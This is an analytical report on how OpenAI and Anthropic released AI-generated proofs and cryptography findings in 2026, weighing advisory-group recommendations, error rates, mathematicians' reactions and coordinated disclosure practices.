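AGMAI thinks a lab that publishes proofs nobody understands should help pay for people to understand them, and should pay more when the results are important or complicated. It wants existing nonprofit institutions, not the lab or AGMAI, to decide who gets the money. *Reseña de «Responsible release of AI-generated mathematics»* (Alonso, 2026) mentions grants and conferences as uses for the money.

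The nonprofit matters because a mathematician who depends on a lab for her next grant may hesitate to call its proof derivative. A company that paid experts directly could also pick the ones who admired its work. But even independent funding gives the lab some influence. If there is plenty of money for studying AI proofs and little for anything else, young mathematicians will study the problems the labs chose to solve. The Leiden working group had feared something similar. A lab could reduce this effect by letting the nonprofit spend part of the money on unrelated mathematics. OpenAI said in October that it would fund workshops, conferences and special programmes on major AI results.

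AGMAI also wants fair access to powerful models, to avoid what Alonso calls a hierarchical division in science. The mathematician Matteo Capucci liked the recommendations, including the request to stop testing. Capucci (2026) took them to mean that labs would help mathematics more by giving every mathematician equal access than by solving problems themselves.

Access would let mathematicians try a lab's model on open problems themselves, though it wouldn't keep those problems open for students, since somebody would soon try the model on all of them. A mathematician who has spent years on a question is more likely than a lab to know whose ideas the solution uses, and to want to explain it to colleagues. Labs have some good reasons to wait before releasing a model, including safety tests, and OpenAI said in September that it was still working out how to make its mathematical abilities more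 widely available. Until it did, people working on famous problems had to wait for OpenAI's next announcement to learn whether its model had solved them, whereas with access they could have tried it and found out that day.

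## OpenAI's release of 722 mathematical manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on open problems in mathematics. Nearly all were produced by the internal model that had solved the Navier–Stokes problem a month before. Mathematicians who had been waiting since 21 September could now see which problems the model had solved, but they also had hundreds of proofs to check and no author to ask about them. OpenAI had read AGMAI's advice a week earlier, so the release shows which of AGMAI's requests it was willing to grant.

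### What OpenAI published

OpenAI put the manuscripts in a repository on GitHub, a site for sharing code and documents. It sorted them into 372 groups of related papers (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI maths release*). OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. Leech and colleagues very roughly convert this to 1 to 20 million tokens, or $100 to $1,000. The Navier–Stokes proof had taken 130 billion tokens, at least 6,500 times as many by that estimate.

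The most celebrated paper is about the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. The zeros that matter are complex numbers with a real part between 0 and 1, and the Riemann hypothesis is that this real part is always 1/2. Mathematicians had previously ruled out zeros only near the edges of this range, in a region that narrows as the imaginary part grows. OpenAI's 199-page proof shows that none of these zeros has a real part above 7/8 or, by symmetry, below 1/8. The number of primes below *x* therefore differs from the predicted number by at most roughly *x*^(7/8). The Riemann hypothesis would reduce this limit to about *x*^(1/2). For *x* = 10^16, the two limits are roughly 10^14 and 10^8.

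Another paper proves the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimization problems, improving even slightly on a standard method's approximation is as hard as finding an exact answer. A third shows that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. Leech and colleagues counted 90 of the problems on a list of the 500 most important in mathematics, although AI models had drawn up the list. Only 21 percent of the results were counterexamples. Most were general proofs, which are usually harder to find by brute-force search.

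### The success rate

OpenAI said it had given the model about 4,000 problems, and it published on 372 of them. By Leech and colleagues' count, it claimed full solutions for 63 percent of those 372 and solutions to special cases for another 27 percent.

| What counts as a success | Number | Share of 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Full solutions | about 234 | 5.9% |
| Full solutions and special cases | about 335 | 8.4% |
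| All groups | 372 | 9.3% |

These percentages mix two units. The 4,000 are questions that OpenAI put to the model, while the 372 are groups into which OpenAI later sorted the papers. If one theorem settled two questions on the list, such as a conjecture about surfaces and a similar one about higher-dimensional shapes, OpenAI might put everything in one group, and the two solved questions would count as one success. A single question that led to two unrelated theorems might count as two successes. Dividing 722 by 4,000 would be worse, since some manuscripts exist only to support others.

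Two results, the zeta function theorem and a case of the Hodge conjecture, don't belong in the calculation, because OpenAI produced them outside its standard procedure.

The model appears to have fully solved about one problem in 17 and obtained a publishable result on about one in 11. A better estimate would require a list of the 4,000 problems and the outcome of each. Leech and colleagues contrast the October rate with the 45 percent in an earlier OpenAI announcement. Easier problems or more computing could explain a gap that large, so both rates are hard to interpret without a description of the problems.

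The three-hour average has a similar weakness because it excludes failed attempts. If every failed attempt used as much computing as a successful one, the whole exercise would have cost between $400,000 and $4 million at Leech and colleagues' prices, which is still cheap for several hundred theorems.

### Errors and corrections

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after it published them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that two others depended on. By 10 October OpenAI had repaired 14 more. The New York Times also reported corrections and withdrawals, in an article that The Straits Times republished as *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* (2026).

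The 17 faulty papers are 2.4 percent of the 722, but the true error rate could be higher because hardly anyone had read the rest by then. A mathematician who had worked on Navier–Stokes told The Next Web he doubted that OpenAI had properly checked them all, and OpenAI warned that some results without a formal version could have problems. Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026), a summary of The Verge's reporting, says OpenAI had formalized the main results of 300 of the 719 remaining manuscripts, or 42 percent.

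That 42 percent is much more likely to be correct than the rest. On 20 November, Aaronson noted in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that nobody had yet had to retract an AI result with a Lean certificate, while several without one had failed. The formal statement of the zeta function theorem is nine lines long and uses a standard library's definition of the function, so a specialist can quickly confirm that it is the right statement.

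The sign error also showed how one mistake can spread when the papers in a release cite each other. The proof about equations in fractions relies on two other new manuscripts. If each of the three had an independent 95 percent chance of being correct, the whole argument would have an 86 percent chance.

OpenAI handled the errors well. It had promised to fix problems quickly and keep every earlier version public. It withdrew the three papers within a day and recorded the reason in the repository's history. This is modest evidence of goodwill, because outsiders would soon have found the mistake, and OpenAI would have looked much worse if it had been caught hiding it.

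### How closely OpenAI followed AGMAI's advice

*Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* came out on 29 September. The table compares its requests with what OpenAI had done when it published the manuscripts, or promised in the announcement.

| What AGMAI asked for | What OpenAI did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Stop testing advanced problems on models outsiders can't use | Defended the tests and said they should continue | Not met |
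| Release significant results as soon as possible | Published a week after the advice | Met |
| Find and cite earlier ideas | Included citations, but an expert found those in one major paper confusing | Partly met |
| Write each proof as a readable paper | Published papers of very uneven quality | Partly met |
| Use a scholarly repository that no lab controls | Used its own, and said it was exploring alternatives | Not met |
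| Record changes and make the papers citable | Kept earlier versions and gave each paper a citation block | Met |
| Publish the prompts and a summary of the reasoning for each result | Did so for ten results | Partly met |
| Name the model and give the time and cost for each result | Called it an "internal frontier model" and gave an average amount of computing | Partly met |
| Formalize proofs as far as possible | Formalized 42 percent and promised more | Partly met |
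| Report how many comparable problems the model failed to solve | Gave the total number of problems tried | Met |
| Explain the choice of problems | Gave no explanation in the announcement | Not met |
| Fund human understanding, and let nonprofits choose the recipients | Promised workshops, conferences and special programmes, without naming a sum or who would choose | Partly met |
| Give fair access to powerful models | Said it was working to release the model | Not met |

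A week was too short to rewrite 722 papers by hand, but OpenAI could have used AI for much of the work. Dana Moshkovitz, a computer scientist who had spent years trying to prove the Unique Games Conjecture, read OpenAI's proof on the night it came out. In messages that her husband, Aaronson, quoted in *The Mathocalypse*, she called the paper "so horribly written that it's impossible to read it without AI help" and complained that it invoked earlier work without explaining how it got around known obstacles. When she asked Astra, OpenAI's public model, for a reasonable statement of two properties that the proof needed, it produced one by combining claims from throughout the paper.

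So a model that OpenAI already sold could make the proof clearer. AGMAI had asked labs to do the best they could with their models before leaving the rest to mathematicians, and OpenAI evidently hadn't. Even at $100 a paper, another round of rewriting would have cost about $72,000. OpenAI did have a person edit the zeta function paper for readability, so someone there had considered human readers. In its announcement, OpenAI committed to better citations and exposition next time.

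OpenAI's failure to publish the other 362 prompts is also hard to excuse. If they all followed one template, publishing them would have taken little work and given rivals no new information, but if they differed, readers need them to judge how much the staff helped.

The count of attempts is the best evidence in the table that the advice, or concern for readers, changed OpenAI's behaviour. In August, OpenAI published ten successes without saying how many problems it had tried. This time it disclosed more than 3,600 failures, which a lab that wanted only a good headline might have left out. But the disclosure did OpenAI little harm, because solving one in 11 famous problems is still very impressive, and leaving the number out would have been conspicuous after AGMAI's public request.

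### Using the advisers' names

OpenAI wrote in its announcement that it had consulted AGMAI and "drawn on their advice". Near the end, it argued that it was important to continue evaluating internal models on mathematics, but did not mention that AGMAI had asked labs to stop doing this. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) put the two statements side by side and reported that the model had continued producing proofs while mathematicians were still debating the September announcement.

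The dates in the manuscripts' file names fit that report. The Unique Games paper is dated 23 September, a paper on fast matrix multiplication 2 October, and one on quantum computing 5 October. These dates show that work on the results continued until the day before the release, but they don't prove that OpenAI started new problems after AGMAI's request, because they may be the dates on which the model finished writing.

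"Drawn on" is accurate, since OpenAI did take some of the advice, but it misleadingly suggested approval. AGMAI says that companies remain responsible for their own decisions. Yet Aaronson, who follows these events closely, wrote the next day that OpenAI had released the results "on the recommendation of its advisory group". This was partly true, because AGMAI had asked labs to publish significant results quickly, but it hadn't endorsed the way OpenAI got them. Hairer had expected this sort of publicity when he agreed to join. OpenAI could have prevented much of the confusion with a sentence saying which request it was refusing.

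### OpenAI's reasons

OpenAI said it wanted to "push the frontier of human knowledge" and help mathematicians make further progress. This was a strong argument for publishing by October, when the company had the proofs and people were still working on the problems. Anyone can use a published theorem for free, and within days Leech and colleagues pointed to follow-up work on the zeta function result. In an update on 9 October, Aaronson wrote that he knew of no direct practical use for any of the results, but had no doubt that mathematicians who understood the new ideas would find some. One of the papers speeds up the Fourier transform, a basic tool of signal processing, by so little that he didn't expect anyone to use it.

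The company had also talked in September about preparing the field for what its model could do. A release covering most of mathematics does this better than a single theorem. A student choosing a thesis topic in group theory could see that the model had solved nearly all the famous problems there, and could tell from the total of 4,000 that most of the problems OpenAI had tried were still open. But mathematicians weren't allowed to try the model, which made it harder to prepare for.

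OpenAI's third reason was that testing internal models speeds up the development of tools for scientists. This argument had become stronger over the summer, because public models were solving nearly 90 percent of FrontierMath's hardest problems. Once a model can solve almost all the problems in the available tests, a lab needs harder ones. Unsolved problems are an obvious choice, since scientists will want to use the model on questions whose answers nobody knows.

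OpenAI could have measured the model with far fewer than 4,000 problems. A random sample of 400 would have given a success rate within three percentage points of the full result about 19 times in 20. The model would have solved about 37 problems instead of 372, and mathematicians would have had longer to work on the rest. Comparing performance across fields might justify using 1,000 or more, but OpenAI didn't explain why it needed 4,000. The size of the test therefore suggests that OpenAI wanted the theorems, or the attention they would bring, as well as the measurement.

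The mathematician Melissa Lee suggested in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) that OpenAI may have released the manuscripts to change the subject after the Navier–Stokes dispute. She suggested it may also have wanted to support the idea that its models were close to human ability in general, ahead of a share sale that it reportedly hoped would value the company at up to $1.4 trillion.

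The first theory explains little, because OpenAI had already announced the results in September and would have had to publish them eventually. The new release also revived the complaints about credit. The share sale is a more plausible reason for testing thousands of well-known problems, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI published on 6 October, just after AGMAI had asked for a prompt release. The announcement was also restrained. It named no theorems, whereas the August announcement had exaggerated how new its results were. The praise came from mathematicians such as Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University, who wrote that the zeta function proof would have been "an instant Fields Medal" for a human.

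### Power or scholarship

In a statement the next day, the Association for Human Mathematics (AHM, 2026) accused OpenAI of claiming legitimacy from AGMAI while ignoring its central request. AHM wrote that releasing over 700 files at once was "not a demonstration of scholarship, but a demonstration of power". It rejected OpenAI's view that the release advanced mathematics, and it urged mathematicians to stop working with the company. Tao republished the statement on his blog as a guest post.

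The charge that OpenAI was exercising power is a good description of what happened, whatever the company intended. A scholar who proves a theorem is expected to understand it, credit earlier work and answer questions in seminars. OpenAI left most of this to people who had not agreed to do it. In one evening it also changed what thousands of specialists would work on, and they had no way to refuse. A university group with the same proofs would have needed its colleagues' goodwill to get jobs and grants, so it would have had much more reason to consult them.

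AHM's statement went too far in other places. Number theorists would learn something important from a proof that the zeta function has no zeros with real part greater than 7/8. AHM also accused OpenAI of "total disregard" for the norms of research, even though OpenAI had published how many attempts it made and logged its errors. And AHM didn't say what OpenAI should have done with the several hundred proofs it had.

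A boycott would hurt OpenAI somewhat, because it needs mathematicians to check results and to join its staff. But specialists would still have to read the proofs that affect their own work, and fewer people would be pressing OpenAI to write them better. Aaronson pointed out that AHM speaks for its members, not for mathematicians in general.

### How other mathematicians reacted

The Verge interviewed more than three dozen mathematicians, who used words such as "overwhelming" and "surreal". Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) collected signed replies, most written within two days. These replies are first impressions and can't show how common each opinion was.

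Particular proofs delighted some mathematicians. Roman Sauer's favourite trick is to replace a geometric shape with an object from ergodic theory, the study of how systems behave on average over time. He had used it in a paper with Sabine Braun, and Hannah Alpert had extended the work. He found the trick and both papers in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that he said "could not be farther apart". He called the solutions deeply creative and said he was stunned. Tim Santens had considered the zeta function result "complete science fiction".

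Aaronson called 6 October "surely one of the biggest days in mathematical history". In 2007 he and Greg Kuperberg had asked whether a quantum computer with the right source of answers could carry out any quantum operation efficiently. The model proved that it could, though most people in the field had expected the opposite. Aaronson also observed that almost no human had understood any of the proofs yet. One result on his list, about the limits of simple quantum circuits, answered a question that many of his colleagues had been close to settling.

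The proof took away the central problem of Moshkovitz's career. She was relieved that the conjecture was true, as she had always believed, and thought there was "a lot for us to learn from the aliens". The proof relied on a strange new code, and she still thought a more natural one might exist. She can look for it, though a second proof will bring her less credit than the first would have.

Xiaolei Wu woke up on the last day of a national holiday in China to find that almost all the major problems in his field had been solved. Nicholas Williams was sad for people who like solving problems. Henry Bradford worried most about the next generation, because it takes years to become good enough to contribute and bright young people may no longer see a reason to try.

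Henry Wilton wrote the angriest of these replies. He thought the release was just what OpenAI would do if it were trying to ruin the field, and that the company would gladly sacrifice the field's structures for money. He argued that open problems are a resource that mathematicians built up over decades, and that they give the field its goals. He objected to papers without named authors and to OpenAI bypassing journals. He also complained that its models had learned to reason from work mathematicians had made available for free.

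Wilton's complaint about the lost problems describes the harm well, but it isn't evidence of the motive he alleges, because OpenAI would have done the same damage if it had released the papers purely out of enthusiasm for mathematics. He was also wrong to say that OpenAI had shared nothing about its failures. Marcus (2026) made the same mistake in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, but his other criticisms were better. He pointed out that without a description of the model, its training or its procedure, nobody could tell whether its ability would carry over to subjects where a computer can't check the answers.

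### Other ways to release the results

Keeping the results secret would have suited OpenAI only if it wanted to hide its abilities from rivals. If it had also said nothing in September, students could have finished their theses and received credit for solving their problems until another lab solved them, which might have taken only weeks. Meanwhile, everybody else would have gone without the theorems. After the September announcement, secrecy would have been the worst choice for mathematicians because it would have prolonged that month's uncertainty.

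A gradual release would have been better for most of the field. OpenAI could have started with the 300 formalized manuscripts and a list of every problem it believed it had solved, then published the other manuscripts as it checked and rewrote them. At 20 groups a week, all 372 groups would have taken about 19 weeks. Readers would have had better papers, and the three papers with the sign error might never have appeared. OpenAI would have had to publish interdependent papers together.

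People whose problems came late would have had to wait for the proofs, and some would rather have had a bad paper at once. OpenAI could have let them ask for early copies. First Proof's organisers had posted encrypted answers in February and revealed them later, and OpenAI could have used the same method to show when it had each proof, without risking its claim to be first. It would, however, have lost the effect of announcing everything on one day.

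Letting mathematicians use the model first would have given them the most control. Wu had tried many times to settle one of the group theory problems with ChatGPT, and supposed he had failed because he lacked the newest model or enough tokens. With OpenAI's internal model, he might have found the proof himself. OpenAI would have gained expert testers, but the mathematicians would have got much of the credit. OpenAI would also have had to give access widely, or people with friends at the company would have beaten everyone else to the best problems.

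Safety may have been a reason to wait. *AI is solving math problems faster than humans can understand the solutions* (Markianos, 2026) reports that OpenAI cancelled a new model over safety fears in late September. If that model produced the proofs, which is unclear, OpenAI had a good reason not to sell it to the public, though it might still have let selected mathematicians submit problems under supervision.

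### Later results and promises

A stronger result superseded the zeta function theorem within seven weeks. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic employee in the Navier–Stokes dispute, announced that he had used Anthropic's models to prove the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which puts all the zeros on the middle line. He released 17.4 million lines of Lean code with the proof.

Unlike OpenAI's release, this one was a single result with a named person behind it, and a computer had checked the whole proof before outsiders had to rely on it. But Alpöge could hardly have read its 17.4 million lines, and Aaronson expected mathematicians to need years to reconstruct the ideas. Noah Snyder suggested in a comment on Aaronson's post that a human might have proved the hypothesis several months earlier, in 2 percent of the pages. Anyone who had spent October studying OpenAI's weaker theorem could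 still learn from its methods, but the theorem was now a special case of the new result.

Three days later Anthropic proved Valiant's conjecture, which had been open since the 1970s and is an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem. The conjecture is that no short sequence of additions and multiplications can compute the permanent, a quantity defined like the determinant of a matrix but without the minus signs. Aaronson (2026) reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that OpenAI released its own proof, with a somewhat weaker bound, later the same day. A second proof can teach mathematicians something the first does not. The timing also suggests that OpenAI hurried to share the credit, although it may already have been about to publish.

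OpenAI's October release included a method for multiplying two large *n* × *n* matrices in about *n*^(9/4) steps, compared with *n*^3 for the method taught in school. On 24 November OpenAI published a proof that no method can have a smaller exponent. Aaronson (2026) writes in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that he had never expected such a proof to be much easier than settling P versus NP.

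OpenAI was now publishing results one at a time, which gave specialists a better chance to read each one. It put both November papers in the same GitHub repository it had used in October, which it controlled, although it had said seven weeks earlier that it was exploring community-hosted alternatives. Anthropic also used its own GitHub repository for the proof of Valiant's conjecture, so neither lab had adopted AGMAI's advice on hosting. Depositing a paper elsewhere takes little effort, and OpenAI could have done it while keeping its own copy. The delay is slight evidence that independent hosting wasn't a priority, though an independent repository may also need time to decide whether to accept papers without human authors.

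OpenAI gave no date for releasing the model and said only that it would share more about the workshops soon. A delay of a few months on either wouldn't show bad faith. The model's release will be poor evidence of goodwill, because OpenAI makes money by selling access to its models. The workshops could be better evidence, particularly if OpenAI lets independent institutions spend the money and continues to pay after press attention has shifted to newer theorems.

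## Anthropic's 3-SAT and lattice cryptography papers

OpenAI published most of the mathematics that researchers complained about in 2026, so the complaints might reflect only that company's habits. Anthropic provides a comparison. In October, it had an unpublished proof when OpenAI announced the same result. It published a theoretical attack on new encryption standards the following month.

### Two refutations in one day

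A *3-SAT* puzzle consists of yes-or-no choices and a list of conditions. Each condition involves three of the choices, such as "Ann comes, or Bob comes, or Carl stays away". The goal is to determine whether any set of choices satisfies every condition. Trying all the possibilities takes about a million steps for 20 choices and a trillion for 40.

Programmers have much better methods than trying every possibility, but with every method known before October, the time needed to solve the hardest puzzles still doubled whenever the puzzle grew by some fixed number of choices. The *Exponential Time Hypothesis* (ETH) was the conjecture that no method can avoid this. Cook (2026) explains in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* that ETH concerns only the worst case. Computer scientists had assumed ETH in many proofs that other problems are hard, and those proofs now rest on a false premise.

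Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model found a faster algorithm on 16 October, using 14 million tokens of output and no human input. The company's researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation. On 26 October, OpenAI announced that its own model had refuted the exponential time hypothesis. Popular AI's *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (2026) reports that OpenAI released a manuscript and Lean files. Anthropic posted its paper at 10:12 p.m. California time on 26 October.

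Neither release helps anyone solve real puzzles. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that even the better version of OpenAI's algorithm tries every possibility unless the puzzle has at least 2^131071 choices and conditions. That number has more than 39,000 digits, and no computer could store such a puzzle.

The two teams seem to have worked independently, as Самойлова (2026) reported in *Модели OpenAI и Anthropic одновременно опровергли гипотезу экспоненциального времени*. Anthropic's paper appeared with 92 references and a Lean version, which would have been hard to produce in an evening. But readers have only Anthropic's word for the date of 16 October.

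### What a rival's announcement does to the value of waiting

In the payoff model at the start, being first was worth $5 million and being second $1 million. If a rival had a 5 percent chance of publishing in any given week, another week of editing would have cost Anthropic an expected $200,000.

Once OpenAI had published, Anthropic couldn't win back the $4 million by hurrying. It could still get credit as an independent discoverer, but that credit fades fast, because a proof published weeks later looks like a copy. If the credit was worth $1 million that night and $500,000 a week later, a week's delay was now certain to cost $500,000. So a lab that has been patient for ten days may have good reason to publish within hours of its rival.

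The speed also helped computer scientists. Hardly anyone had read OpenAI's proof that night, so a second machine-checked proof made it much harder to doubt that ETH was false. After that, a clear explanation would have been more useful to them than a fast one.

Anthropic could have avoided most of this pressure by posting an encrypted copy of its proof on 16 October, as First Proof's organisers had done with their answers.

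The roles were reversed on 23 November, when OpenAI released its proof of Valiant's conjecture hours after Anthropic's. So both companies have rushed to share the credit for a result.

Anthropic followed some of AGMAI's advice. It gave the date, the amount of output and the extent of human help, and it used Hexagon, a repository with pages for contributing organisations, instead of its own GitHub account. Hexagon labelled the paper to show that people understood only "some parts" of it. But in its statement about how it found the proof, Anthropic didn't say how many other problems the model had tried, so readers can't calculate the model's success rate. OpenAI's August release had the same omission.

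### What lattice cryptography protects

Encryption depends on mathematical problems that attackers can't solve in a reasonable time. RSA, for example, relies on how hard it is to find the prime factors of a huge number. A large enough quantum computer could find them, and spies can already record encrypted messages in the hope of reading them once such a machine exists. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has therefore published standards for *post-quantum cryptography*, which is meant to resist quantum computers.

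Two of these standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, depend on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. ML-KEM lets two computers agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA lets a computer check who signed a message or a software update. According to Martin (2026), in The Record article *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, about 70 percent of the browser traffic that reaches Cloudflare, which runs part of the internet's infrastructure, already uses ML-KEM, usually together with an older method.

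Someone who discovers a practical attack on a system like this can hurt its users by publishing too early or too late. If she publishes before they can switch, criminals learn the attack too. If she waits, people keep trusting and companies keep installing a system that somebody else may already be breaking. Both dangers are worse in cryptography than with an ordinary software bug, because replacing an algorithm can take years and doesn't protect messages that an attacker has already recorded.

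### Warning people first

Security researchers deal with this through *coordinated disclosure*. Whoever finds a flaw reports it privately to the people who can fix it, and the two sides agree on when to publish it. A deadline, often 90 days, keeps a manufacturer from delaying forever.

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, published on 28 July 2026, described an attack on HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme that no production system used. The newsletter qtonicquantum reports that Anthropic had told HAWK's designers in June and coordinated the release with them. The designers withdrew the scheme 17 hours after publication.

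Mathematicians had no equivalent practice, mainly because they had rarely needed one. A new theorem seldom helps anyone do harm, and until 2026 nobody could solve a hundred open problems at once. It is also harder for mathematicians to know whom to warn. Someone who finds a flaw in a product can tell its maker, but nobody keeps a list of the students working on each conjecture.

A warning would also serve a different purpose from one in coordinated disclosure, which often requires a delay so that a software company can repair its product. AGMAI asked for prompt publication because secrecy only wastes the time of a student working on a problem that OpenAI has already solved.

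Some results belong to both fields, and a lab can't always tell in advance which theorems will matter to code-breakers. By the end of November, researchers had used OpenAI's refutation of ETH to design new attacks on structured lattices, the kind used in ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Those attacks endanger nobody if they need inputs as enormous as the original algorithm does.

### The lattice papers

Anthropic shared its lattice results with the US government and several independent cryptographers on 16 November, two weeks before publishing them, according to *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026). One of the four papers describes a faster way for a quantum computer to solve certain problems about structured lattices. The other three strengthen the case for cryptography based on unstructured lattices, which is slower but may give attackers less to exploit.

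Some of the cryptographers who received the results belonged to the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a new panel of 21 experts from universities and companies. CIRG advises on how to disclose a break and communicate with the people it affects. Its members serve in a personal capacity.

CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), published the same day as the papers, concluded that the attack falls far short of compromising ML-KEM or ML-DSA. The attack would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations, even against the weakest versions and on assumptions that favour the attacker. Older attacks need much less computation and are still impractical.

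The new method gains its advantage as the blocks that make up a lattice get larger. ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep the block size fixed and become more secure by adding blocks, so the attack gains little advantage against them. CIRG expected people to improve the attack soon, but left open whether any improvement would make the standards easier to break. It advised organisations to continue switching to the new standards, because a far smaller quantum computer could break the old systems. It also wanted NIST to standardise alternatives based on different designs.

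On 3 December NIST (2026) wrote that it had assessed Anthropic's results and "remains confident in the security of our post-quantum cryptography standards". It urged organisations to switch to them faster.

### Headlines and assessments

Rumours had been building for two weeks when the papers came out. On 26 November, *Nature* asked whether AI had "just cracked Internet encryption". Four days later, Tangermann (2026) published *Rumors of an Apocalyptic Cryptography Vulnerability at a Top AI Lab*. Its full headline also said that Germany's cybersecurity agency was warning that RSA may have been cracked, but according to the article, the agency was only reviewing claims that someone had cracked it.

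Aaronson offered reassurance before the papers appeared, writing on 27 November that the result he had specific information about would bring no "imminent danger for any currently deployed cryptosystems", as quoted in America 2.0's *Has RSA encryption been broken?* (2026). After publication, the specialist press agreed. Martin called the discovery "not a threat" in a headline in The Record, and Ryan (2026) told customers of the security firm Trail of Bits that lattice-based cryptography was not broken, in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*.

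Reviewing the results before publication probably fed the rumours. China's Science and Technology Daily reported that the schedule for a closed meeting at MIT on 17 November, with many of the same participants as CIRG, had listed a session on Anthropic's results that was later renamed "discussion". On the weekend before publication, Steve Weis, an engineer at Anthropic, posted a link to CIRG's website, which promised a forthcoming statement. Otto (2026), in *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries*, reports that Weis later said he hadn't meant it as an announcement. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When*, found it somewhat ironic that the public treated a group set up to give measured advice as evidence of a catastrophe.

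### The findings the labs kept back

The rumours were partly right. On 2 December three US agencies said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography now in use, but that these did not pose "an immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin 2026, *Feds*). In a joint statement with OpenAI three days later, Anthropic (2026) confirmed that researchers at both companies had separately found these weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are unrelated to the lattice papers.

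Neither company has named the affected systems. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) inferred from the wording of the government's guidance that 256-bit elliptic curves, which protect much of the web, are probably broken or much weaker than experts had thought. He called the lattice result "completely theoretical" and thought it had received too much attention.

The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They said they test models on cryptography to learn what the models can do before release and to give defenders time. Those are good reasons for the tests and for an early warning, but the government has conflicting interests. The National Security Agency (NSA) protects American systems and also breaks foreign ones, so it may want to use a weakness that other countries' citizens want fixed.

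Silence also creates risks at home. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, pointed out that NIST's statement named no algorithms and didn't seem to cover the private findings. He feared that organisations without solid information would rush their upgrades and take important systems offline. The government could reduce that risk by naming the affected systems, which would reveal less than publishing the method of attack. But naming them would still show attackers where to look, and outsiders can't judge how much that would help them.

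Withholding the methods is only weak evidence of goodwill, since a lab that published a working attack on the web would face public fury and probably lawsuits. The joint statement shows two rivals waiting together, which removes most of the fear of being second. The labs may not be free to choose next time. Soghoian cites a Reuters report of 6 December that the NSA had shut down the labs' cryptography research and proposed rules for any that continues, including a "first look" at findings.

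### Caution, credibility or publicity?

Anthropic risked losing priority by waiting two weeks for review. It had lost first place on ETH the month before, ten days after its model found the algorithm, and OpenAI was also testing its models on cryptography. If Anthropic had wanted the most frightening headline, it would have published alone. Instead it gave up some control of the story, because CIRG was free to call the attack "galactic", meaning too slow to be practical.

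But the review also benefited Anthropic commercially. In April 2024 a preprint claiming a fast quantum attack on lattices alarmed cryptographers for eight days, until readers found a fatal error. Anthropic had Lean versions of its proofs, but Lean can't show what an attack means for real systems, and a company that exaggerated the practical effects would look foolish. CIRG's statement opened by welcoming such research "with responsible disclosure of the results", which was valuable because it came from the people best able to criticise the work.

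A lab that cared only about its reputation might therefore have done the same. The review most likely served both caution and credibility. Caution is somewhat more plausible as a motive because Anthropic had followed the same practice months earlier when it disclosed its findings on HAWK, a scheme few people outside the field had heard of. Anthropic also reported that it had found no better attack for ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system. Nobody outside the lab could have discovered this failure, and knowing about it helps defenders. CIRG asked labs to go further and say what they had tried and how much effort they had spent on each system.

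Anthropic's silence during the rumours is harder to defend. It didn't answer Otto's questions on 29 November, when a sentence saying that the coming papers had nothing to do with RSA would have calmed many people. It may have felt unable to say even that, because if it already knew about the other weaknesses, any denial would have led reporters to ask which systems it could not vouch for.

In *Anthropic's AI encryption scare was a PR stunt. It didn't break anything*, Walsh (2026) argued that the companies' employees know how much damage their vague warnings do. He was right about the harm. Security staff had to drop other work to answer worried customers and journalists, none of whom had any part in Anthropic's decisions. His claim that the scare was a PR stunt fits the evidence less well. Much of the alarm came from *Nature*, the Guardian, Aaronson and Elon Musk, and Anthropic played down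 the danger when it published. Weis's link added to the alarm, but only after three days of headlines. Walsh was also writing the day before the government revealed that there were other findings.

Anthropic had a financial reason to want attention, because it filed to go public on 26 October, the same day as the two ETH refutations and five weeks before the lattice papers. Investors may pay more for shares in a company whose models make famous discoveries. However, OpenAI's announcement explains the timing of the ETH paper much better than the filing does. Anthropic also publishes so often that some major result was likely to appear in the five weeks before the lattice papers, whatever its motives. If the chance was 90 percent for a company courting investors and 80 percent for one that wasn't, the timing would raise an observer's estimate that Anthropic was courting investors from 50 percent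 to 53 percent.

The July disclosure came before the filing, which suggests that Anthropic didn't adopt its cautious habits to impress investors. This isn't conclusive, since a company starts preparing for a share sale long before it files. A sudden change in what Anthropic published, or an email showing that it chose the date with investors in mind, would be much better evidence about its motives than the order of events. An encryption scare also probably doesn't help to sell shares, since it reminds investors that the government may restrict the company's research.
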